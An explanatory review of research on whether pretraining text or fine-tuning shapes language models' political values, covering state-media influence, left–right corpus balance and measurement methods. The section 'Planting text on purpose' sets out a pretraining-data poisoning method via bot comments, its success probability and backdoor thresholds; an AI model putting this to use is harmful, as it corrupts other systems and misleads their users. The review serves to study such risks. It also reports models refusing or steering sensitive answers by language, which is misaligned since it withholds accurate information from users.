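# Whether pretraining text or later fine-tuning determines a language model's political values

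## How models are trained and how their political values are measured

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Their answers to political questions often differ depending on the language of the question and the country of the company that built them. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute the differences to the text from which a model first learns language. Others attribute them to the later, much smaller round of training that turns the model into a chatbot. Still others think this later training mostly adjusts and hides what the model had already learned from the text.

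The language of a prompt can have a large effect on a model's answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's politics in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants compared the unlabelled answers and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as they would have by guessing.

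Current models show a pattern similar to GPT-3.5's. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The pooled answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. On a scale from −100 (full agreement with the Ukrainian side) to +100 (full agreement with the Russian side), they scored −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian.

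Models from different countries also differ when the language stays the same. Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked a panel of models to describe prominent political figures and found that the moral judgements varied with both the model's region of origin and the prompt language. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that in English-language tests the chat version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, strongly favoured China in disputes with other countries, while three Western chat models sided against China.

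Neither pattern is universal. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports only marginal differences between English, Russian, French and Chinese prompts. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) places models by how they would vote on United Nations resolutions. In its results, the developer's country predicts little about a model's position. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet are farthest from the United States, and DeepSeek is closest to France. The studies probably conflict partly because their measures differ considerably.

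### From web text to chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage. The developer gathers a huge corpus, mostly from the web, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The developer doesn't specify political positions at this stage, but the model learns to continue a sentence about a disputed territory the way people who write about that territory tend to, and those people differ between languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that Turkish documents may more often back the Turkish position on the Aegean islands and Greek documents the Greek one, so that a prompt in either language shifts the answer toward that country's position. This is a conjecture, but Waight and colleagues offer a mechanical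 reason to expect it. Chinese and English use different tokens, so what a model learns from Chinese text should most affect its answers to Chinese prompts.

English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Well before teaching a model to chat, a developer selects a training corpus from the web, and that corpus can have a quite different mix of languages. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of its corpus was in languages other than English, a much larger share than most developers allow. Its successor, described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), used a multilingual web collection that was filtered for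 quality. For each of the hundred languages with the most data, the collection keeps only the tenth of documents that an automatic classifier rated highest.

Pretraining produces a base model. It continues text, and if a user types a question it may well produce more questions. Researchers who want an answer have to coax one out: Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, added "Response:" after each question. (Whether a political questionnaire means much when a base model fills it in is a matter of dispute.)

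Training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers. As in pretraining, the model learns to give the next token a higher probability, but now only for tokens in the answers. If those answers take a side on immigration, or always decline to take one, the model learns to do the same, along with a chatbot's conversational style.

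Preference optimisation then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Because people can rank only a limited number of answers, the developer trained a second model, the reward model, to score new answers as those people would have. In the usual method, PPO, the developer then trains the chat model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for diverging from its SFT version. This penalty tends to keep the model near whatever political positions SFT gave it. A newer method, DPO, trains directly on the pairs without a reward model, but still uses the SFT version as a reference point. SimPO removes the reference point as well.

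Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented one such run from start to finish. The run used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material such as mathematics and code, then training on long documents, and finally SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Even at a thousand tokens each, those SFT examples would total less than a two-thousandth of the pretraining text. The ratio varies, but post-training is always the smaller part. Xu and colleagues, for example, ran SFT on roughly 159 billion tokens for their smaller model, which is closer to 1% of its earlier training. The influence of post-training may be larger than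 its size suggests, because it comes last and trains the same behaviour that a political test measures.

Some post-training teaches values deliberately. Xu and colleagues, for example, finished their smaller model with a stage that aligns it to a published charter of principles. The stages of training have also become less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, and Xu and colleagues mixed a little supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data into the last part of continued pretraining (further next-word training of an existing model). A model released as "base" may therefore have been trained on plenty of chatbot-style answers.

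### What counts as a political value, and how to measure one

Researchers in this field mostly define a model's values by the answers it gives. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) define a model's ideology as the fairly stable pattern of positions it expresses when queried repeatedly on political questions. They compare this to placing a legislator on a left–right scale from recorded votes, and they make no claim about belief or any other mental state. Bhatia and colleagues measure a model's stance on a topic such as immigration by estimating the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on it, then averaging over many questions and several answers to each.

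The averaging is essential because a model's answers can change with the wording of the request. For *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) collected about 74,000 passages from 11 models in 16 languages. When the request was neutral, 88% of the variation in where passages fell between the two sides was among passages with the same model, language and topic, and it came from the wording of the request. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, GPT-5 affirmed that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, then reversed itself when a brief counterargument preceded the question. Other positions are much firmer. In the same tests, DeepSeek always sided with the Chinese government on issues concerning that government, whatever the prompting method.

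The oldest measures are questionnaires. The Political Compass test places a respondent on an economic and a social axis. Voting-advice statements, written to match voters with parties, allow a comparison with actual party positions. Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with real votes by asking 43 models how they would vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress. These tests put models on the same scale as people, but they can be coarse. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models stayed on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, but their exact coordinates changed with the language, which a comparison by quadrant alone would miss.

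A forced choice gives a finer reading. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about a dispute between two countries, for example one in which a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. They asked which country acted more justifiably, A or B, and also which acted less justifiably, and dropped scenarios where the two answers did not usually point to the same favourite. They never let the model write anything. They read off the probability it gave to "A" and to "B" as the next token, in both orders of the countries, and took the log-odds:

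log-odds = ln P(A) − ln P(B)

Zero means no preference. A value of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the favoured country, or 73% against 27%. Each added point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 again, so +3 means about 20 to 1, or 95% against 5%. Negative values mean the same odds for the other country. Qwen's chat model averaged +2.91 for China, or about 18 to 1.

This method can fail when a model puts almost no probability on either letter. For most of the 14 models that Bladon and Bent tested, the two letters together received at least 97% of the total probability. For the base version of Mistral 7B, they received 0.04%, and a ratio between two probabilities that small could reflect almost anything.

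Open-ended answers come closest to what a user sees, but a person or a model has to score them. Waight and colleagues used human scorers for part of their work. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the answers to 550 questions, and when two of them checked a sample of 100 by hand, the agreement was 92%. A model used as a judge has political leanings of its own. Amayuelas and colleagues tried three judges from different developers on the same pairs of texts, and the share of pairs graded even-handed ranged from 86% to 97%, though all three judges found the lopsided pairs on the same topics and in the same direction. Comparing results scored by the same judge is therefore safer than relying on absolute levels.

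### What each comparison holds fixed

Nearly all the evidence on where political values come from takes one of four forms.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, two prompt languages | All of the training | The language, and with it the parts of the pretraining and post-training data that weigh most | Chupilkin; the human ratings by Waight and colleagues |
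| Models from two countries, one prompt language | The questions and the scoring | Corpus, filtering, post-training and usually the model's design | Buyl and colleagues |
| A base model and its chat model | Pretraining | Post-training, and often the format of the prompt | Bladon and Bent |
| One model before and after added training | The starting weights | The added text or examples | The added-pretraining experiment by Waight and colleagues |

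Comparing a Chinese model with an American one cannot show whether pretraining or fine-tuning caused a difference in their political values, because the companies differ at both stages. They choose different text, filter it differently, hire different people to write and rank answers, and are subject to different governments. If DeepSeek and GPT answer questions about Taiwan differently, any of these could be the reason.

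Asking a model the same question in Chinese and English keeps the weights constant, but a gap between the answers can come from post-training as well as from the Chinese and English parts of the pretraining corpus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used post-training data in 149 languages, and a developer can easily teach a model one behaviour in Chinese and another in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered sensitive questions about China factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate accounts of Tiananmen in English but refused to discuss it in Chinese. The model clearly had the knowledge, so it was most likely trained to refuse.

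More suggestive results are ambiguous in the same way. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025), a judge model labelled 5.0% of DeepSeek-R1's answers anti-American when the prompt was in simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), 2.4% when it was in traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), and 0.4% when it was in English. This pattern would fit a model that had absorbed mainland text, but it would also fit one whose post-training examples were mostly in simplified characters. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports framing in line with the Chinese state in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones, and the rate was higher for Chinese prompts in every model tested. A shared source such as web text explains that consistency more easily than separate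 decisions by each developer.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and the major Chinese ones did worse in English than in Chinese. The paper interprets this as a sign of deliberate optimisation for foreign readers, which goes further than its data support. With ten questions per language, Qwen and Kimi each differed between languages by only one question, and only DeepSeek's gap (five passes in Chinese, one in English) is sizeable. The result does count against the simplest pretraining explanation, in which Chinese text makes answers worse in Chinese but does not affect answers in English. Finding no gap would not rule out the influence of pretraining text, because, as Waight and colleagues point out, a company could remove the difference between languages with extensive fine-tuning while that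 influence remained.

Comparing a base model with its own chat version isolates the effect of post-training much better, though "base" models may also have been trained on chatbot data. Further training gives the strongest evidence of cause, because the researcher chooses the added text. Waight and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model first answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" with a plain yes, but after further pretraining on 64,000 news articles scripted by the Chinese state, it called China a democratic country. The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but not how much it affected commercial models, where the same text was mixed with trillions of other tokens and followed by different post-training.

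### Direction, strength and reversal

The question of which training stage determines a model's values combines three questions that can have different answers: which stage sets the direction of a value, such as for or against more immigration; which stage sets its strength; and which values a developer can reverse with a modest amount of further training.

In Chupilkin's results, changing the language altered the strength a great deal but did not change the direction in any of the 112 cases. Bhatia and colleagues found a similar split between direction and strength within post-training. SFT on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, made a small Llama model's answers on immigration much more neutral, while SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, made them more supportive. Preference optimisation on standard data then changed little, apparently because the preferred and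 rejected answers differed more in style than in politics. When the researchers built pairs of answers that differed politically, DPO strongly amplified a stance that SFT had already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite one.

Reversibility is the easiest of the three to misread because whatever a model trains on last has an advantage over what came before. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining, the altered Llama model in Waight and colleagues' experiment gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time. This does not show that the original leaning was shallow or that it came from post-training. A value that survives preference optimisation did not necessarily come from pretraining, either. Bhatia and colleagues started from finished base models and did not study the role of pretraining, so their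 experiments show that SFT affected values more than standard preference optimisation did, but not how much the base model had already contributed.

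## The case for pretraining from state-controlled media

Waight and colleagues make the most detailed case for pretraining, and it concerns American models more than Chinese ones. Governments that control the press also shape much of what appears online about their leaders and institutions. Newspapers print official wording, other sites copy it, and censors remove much of the criticism. A California company that gathers web text for pretraining ends up with this slanted coverage in its data, even if nobody intends it. The researchers support the argument with six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 countries. They concede that no single study is decisive and that each has other possible explanations.

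### State media in the training text

In the first study, researchers searched for state-written text in CulturaX, a public corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens derived from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use. They started from two collections of Chinese news, which they together call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to government-issued scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

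They compared the five-word sequences in these articles with those in each of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, and counted a match when the similarity was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this threshold is low, two assistants read a sample of pairs. One judged that 86% of the pairs just above the threshold involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

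About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, and stayed close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

On some topics, 24% of pages contain state phrasing, but that phrasing makes up a smaller share of the text. Many of the matching pages combine a passage of official wording with other material. Most are not reprints of a state article, and only 12% came from a known government or news site. Waight and colleagues think this wording most often reaches these pages through the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet. The count excludes material that the state influenced without scripting and material that censors deleted.

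Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can search those companies' corpora in the same way, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced a close match to the rest. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as the other phrases.

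To check whether official slogans are simply predictable, the researchers counted how many different ways each phrase's opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. The state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones: 6% had only one ending, against 44% of the ordinary phrases, many of which were copyright notices and disclaimers. In a harder test, the researchers took one random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 widely reprinted scripted articles. Together, the models reproduced only 37 of these passages, but a model is very unlikely to produce even one by chance, so at least some full articles were probably in the training data.

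However, memorising the Communist Party's slogans doesn't necessarily make a model favour the party. The model could recite them perfectly and still describe the party critically when asked about it.

### Adding state media to Llama

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model, Llama 2 13B, because the ideal test, training a large model from scratch once with state media and once without, costs far too much. They chose Llama 2 13B partly because its original training data contained very little Chinese, and so almost no Chinese state media.

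They made three versions of the model, each with a different diet of Chinese text:

- **Scripted news**, which the government had written.
- **Unscripted news** from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length.
- **General web text** from CulturaX, after removing documents that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

The researchers trained each version on 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens and saved a copy every 6,400 examples. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then gave every copy the same SFT on 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English. A comparison model received the same SFT but no training on the added Chinese text.

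The test was 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the altered model's answer with the comparison model's and picked the one more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the altered model's answer about half the time. After the altered model was trained on 6,400 scripted examples (at most 3.3 million tokens), GPT-4o picked its answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of added text also raised the rate, but by less.

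The answers to individual questions were less orderly than the averages. These are from the final copies, translated from Chinese and shortened:

| Added Chinese text | Is China an autocracy? | Are local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, and the system is multi-party |
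| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid | Yes, but the government may influence results |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, with strict oversight |

The contrast between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative part of the experiment. Both kinds of article came from state-controlled newspapers, in the same language and the same years, so the Chinese language or the style of Chinese journalism can't easily explain why the scripted articles had more effect. The match isn't perfect, because the topics were broad categories such as local politics, and scripted articles may well have dealt more often with the leaders and institutions that the questions were about.

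General web text also moved answers in China's favour, even after the researchers removed documents that overlapped with their state collections. Part of the gap between Chinese and English answers in commercial models may therefore come from what Chinese writers ordinarily say about their own country, rather than from state media. Censorship affects ordinary writing too, so it is hard to say how much of what they write is independent of the state.

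The effect also depended heavily on the language of the question. It was largest in simplified Chinese, the script of the added articles, and smaller in English. Among the other languages tested, it was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which is also the order in which they share tokens with simplified Chinese. It was weaker in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. This suggests that much of what the model learned was tied to the characters of the added articles, since a general opinion of China would be expected to appear about equally in every language. The result gave the researchers a pattern to look for in commercial models, whose training they could not alter.

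The main result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, when they used a smaller set of LoRA weights, and when GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing two. But the effect shrank for all three diets when they translated the SFT examples into Chinese. There were fewer than 7,000 of these examples, all general-purpose instructions that weren't designed to change the model's politics. A company that post-trains its model extensively in Chinese might therefore remove much more of the effect, even without trying to.

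### The same pattern in commercial models

If commercial models learned from state media in this way, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In one test of this, human raters judged GPT-3.5's Chinese-prompted answer more favorable 75.3% of the time. Waight and colleagues also ran a larger audit with 828 questions about six countries and an AI judge. On questions about China, the judge rated the Chinese-prompted answer more favorable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the larger model had the higher percentage.

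Questions about the United States and Britain produced no clear pattern, but on questions about Russia and North Korea, the judge favoured the Chinese-prompted answer between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time. This fits the pretraining explanation, since Chinese state media often defends other authoritarian governments. It seems unlikely that an American company would have trained its models to describe North Korea more favourably in Chinese.

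For the fifth study, the researchers used real users' questions instead of their own. They took 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

These findings could also arise because people tend to write well of their own country and a model picks up the habit along with the language. The sixth study tests this explanation. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so one government's media policy can dominate what people write in it. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. If ordinary patriotism were the cause, answers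 in Swedish should favour Sweden about as much as answers in Turkmen favour Turkmenistan. Instead, answers in the national language were more favourable than English ones mainly where the press was less free. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were somewhat more critical.

The pattern held under several checks. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, so the languages of the lowest-ranked countries don't simply produce more favorable answers about every country. Comparing against Spanish or Chinese instead of English changed little, except for Claude Sonnet against Chinese. Still, this is a correlation across 37 countries. Only six are in the lowest category (India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan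 and Vietnam), and they differ from the Nordic countries in wealth and the amount of text they have online, as well as in press freedom. The differences were also much smaller for questions about named leaders, especially in the Claude models, which the researchers attribute to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. If they are right, post-training can hide the influence of pretraining data on one kind of question and leave it visible on another.

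A side study on vaccines is, to my mind, better evidence for the general mechanism than its place in the paper's supplement suggests.

The researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive certain vaccine doses. The models mostly gave the American schedule. But where a country's official schedule differed from the American one, the models were more likely to give the local answer if the country had a larger share of the language's speakers. GPT-4o's estimated chance of giving the local answer rose from 8% for a country with 60% of the speakers to almost 17% for one with 98%. A developer has little reason to teach a model different vaccine schedules in different languages, so the differences more likely come from the pretraining text.

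The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues have since posted reruns with current models on their project site. According to co-author Solomon Messing's summary, every current model tested still gives more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and how far answers in the national language favour the government is −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Newer models also complete many more of the memorised phrases, which Messing expected because they are larger. The reruns add no causal evidence, which still comes from two small Llama models.

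### Objections to the inference

The argument is weakest when it generalizes from those Llama models to commercial ones. In the published peer review, one of the paper's referees argued that a commercial corpus mixes state media with neutral and hostile text, whereas the experiment trained a fairly small model almost entirely on propaganda. On this view, it is unsurprising that the model's answers came to resemble the training text.

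Waight and colleagues replied that state media makes up a large share of CulturaX's text on the most sensitive subjects, and that two of the three sets of text they added were not scripted propaganda. They also pointed out that SFT came after training on the added text. These replies only partly help. Even on the most affected topics, about three-quarters of the Chinese pages in CulturaX had no detectable overlap with state-coordinated media, while in the scripted version every added example was state-written. The SFT was also very light. The Olmo 3 recipe uses more than 300 times as many examples and then adds preference optimisation, which the Llama experiment left out.

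The state articles also had the advantage of coming after all of Llama's original pretraining. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. Llama 2's lack of Chinese made the test cleaner, because any Chinese state media in the model was almost certainly what the researchers had put there. But it also meant that the model had little other Chinese writing about politics to offset the new articles. A model already trained on millions of Chinese pages might have shifted much less.

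The researchers answer more convincingly that the commercial audits don't depend on any of this. They suspect that American companies' post-training is, if anything, unsympathetic to authoritarian governments. Other work has found that training a model to be less toxic in one language also makes it less toxic in others. Yet the influence of state media in Chinese has evidently survived post-training that might have been expected to erase it. This is a strong argument against the idea that American developers deliberately produced the gap.

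It is a weaker argument against the possibility that post-training produced the gap by accident. The audits measure the difference between a model's answers in two languages, and a change in either language could produce that difference. Suppose a base model is mildly favourable to the Chinese government in both languages, and post-training, mostly in English, makes it more critical in English and only slightly more critical in Chinese. The audit would find the same gap. Using Spanish as the comparison language helps a little, but the researchers did that only in the 37-country study, and post-training in Spanish may resemble post-training in English. The direct test would be to ask base models the questions in both languages, but the researchers did not do this in any of the six studies. Bladon and Bent did compare base models with their chat versions, and they attribute national leanings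 mainly to post-training.

Another result suggests that web text can't be the whole explanation. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, the judge found DeepSeek's answer more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Both companies can collect the same public web pages. DeepSeek may have selected different ones, but such a large gap in both languages looks more like a result of how the two companies built their models than the language-dependent effect in the Llama experiment.

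### Planting text on purpose

So far the influence has been a by-product of how states run their media. Waight and colleagues worry that governments will start to target models deliberately. Whether that would work depends on how much planted text gets through a developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They considered an attacker who owns no websites and uses bots to post in public comment sections.

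They multiplied three probabilities. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. When the researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in stored copies of such pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of those, 5.5% got through the filters for length, repetition, language and quality that the makers of Olmo 3 use:

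0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

A comment posted on a random page thus has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus. The researchers note that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same corpus (0.067%), but the comparison assumes that an attacker tries every page on the web and that every comment section is open, although some platforms require an account. An attack could be much smaller, though, since earlier research found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. At 0.13%, getting that many into the corpus would take posts on just under 200,000 pages, which a bot network could easily manage. Changing a model's view of a government would probably take more than a backdoor does, since the planted text has to compete with everything else written on the subject.

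Graf and colleagues then tested whether such text affects a model trained on it. They pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with planted text making up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. The text favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. This design avoids two of the problems with the Llama experiment, because the planted text was mixed in with the other training data and made up only a tiny share of it. The base models still shifted towards the favoured company, and larger models shifted by roughly the same amount as smaller ones.

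SFT then removed most of the shift. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. If that trend continued, post-training would leave very little of the effect in a commercial model, which is hundreds of times larger. Yet in the audits by Waight and colleagues, the larger commercial models had the wider gap between Chinese and English. The two results may be compatible. Chinese state media is present in far more than trace amounts. Graf and colleagues also planted text and fine-tuned in the same language, English, whereas American companies probably do much less of their post-training in Chinese. The Llama experiment is consistent with this, since SFT in Chinese weakened the effect of Chinese articles more than SFT in English did.

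## The case for pretraining from the left–right balance of English text

Large commercial chatbots usually score left of centre on political tests. One explanation is that the English text they learn from also leans left. This version of the pretraining argument requires only a corpus that leans one way and a model that picks up the lean, not censorship or a state press.

### Partisan text and small models

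Much of the later work builds on *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023). They continued pretraining two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left, centre and right, each from news sites and from the forum site Reddit. The Reddit collections each held between 800,000 and 950,000 short posts, or only about 33 to 47 million tokens.

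The researchers then gave the models the 62 statements of the Political Compass test, which scores each axis from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). Because RoBERTa fills in missing words rather than writing replies, the researchers gave it "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "support" with those of words like "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model classified the reply as agreeing or disagreeing.

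Further training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The largest shift was RoBERTa's after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. Most shifts were much smaller. On a 20-point scale, RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after Reddit text and 0.64 after news, and its economic score moved by 0.61 after Reddit text and 0.90 after news. Training on more text and for more passes didn't push the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suggest that a leaning from the original pretraining is hard to change, although the small amount of added text may also explain the result.

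In a second test they split the collections at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases, the models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre, as expected if they were picking up the growing polarisation of American politics.

The test is a reason for caution. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changes a model's scores on this test, but that politically rich text and neutral text don't change them differently. If so, a half-point shift may reflect the extra training more than the politics of the text. I would rely on the finding that scores moved in opposite directions after training on left and right text, which is harder to dismiss.

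Some of the political leaning remained after further training. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the altered RoBERTa models to detect hate speech, using the same examples for each. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts did better than its right-leaning counterpart on hate speech against Black people (89.8 against 88.0) and worse on hate speech against white people (85.1 against 86.9). These differences are small, and training a model to label hate speech is very different from training it to be a chatbot.

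Both models date from 2019, and neither had gone through the post-training that a modern chatbot gets. The experiment shows that partisan text can shift a model's political leaning, but it did not test how much of that shift would remain after post-training.

### Which way ordinary corpora lean

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measures the slant of text that developers actually use, whereas Feng and colleagues chose text for its slant. The current version covers Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose public corpora don't overlap. Olmo 3 was pretrained on Dolma 3 in the main stage and Dolmino 3 in midtraining, Falcon 2 on RefinedWeb, and Pythia on the Pile.

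The researchers drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out code, mathematics and anything not in English. Two open models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. If one model labelled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

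Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1 in the pretraining corpora and much higher in Olmo 3's post-training data, at 6.29 to 1 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 4.47 to 1 for the preference pairs. However, only 2.46% of post-training documents had a political leaning, compared with about 5.4% of pretraining documents.

The direction of the imbalance is more reliable than the exact ratios. On human-labelled news articles, Qwen identified 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may well be larger. For Olmo 2, the previous model in the family, the left-to-right ratios were about 2.75 to 1 in the main pretraining corpus and almost 12 to 1 in the SFT data.

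As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the documents came from. Of the documents they could match to an outlet with a known leaning, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were left-leaning to begin with, so these figures are weaker confirmation than they seem. The check does show that well-known left-leaning outlets supply more of the text than well-known right-leaning ones. It is little use for judging blogs, which made up a larger share of the right-leaning sources than of the left-leaning ones in Olmo 2's corpora.

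*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), by You, Lee and colleagues, found a less uniform pattern in C4, an older web corpus used for Google models such as T5 and PaLM. The researchers had language models rate documents on 15 topics from several assigned political viewpoints, so that no single viewpoint would decide the rating. C4 leaned clearly left on social and cultural topics such as abortion and gender equality, but was fairly balanced on economics.

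That last result seems to conflict with the finding by Ceron and colleagues that all their corpora contained more opposition than support for free-market policies. In Olmo 2's main pretraining corpus, 2,134 documents opposed such policies and 681 supported them. The two teams used different corpora, topics and labelling methods, and I don't know which of these differences explains the disagreement. The claim that the web leans left is better supported for abortion than for taxes.

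### What the correlations can show

Even if a model and its training text both lean left, the text may not be the cause. Ceron and colleagues therefore compared the positions in each corpus with those of the model trained on it, across eight broad policies. Four are usually associated with the left (a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society) and four with the right (free-market economics, budget restraint, limits on immigration, and law and order).

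For the text, a classifier judged whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. For the models, the researchers put 239 policy statements into 72 versions each and sampled 30 answers to every version, or 2,160 answers per statement. Then they calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of eight scores:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the text's stance on policy i, yᵢ is the model's stance, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the eight policies. A value of 1 means the points fall exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

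| Model | Text compared | Correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88, including the final version of Olmo 3, which also scored 0.93 against the preference data. These numbers are high, but each is based on only eight points, so the intervals are wide. Pythia's result isn't statistically significant.

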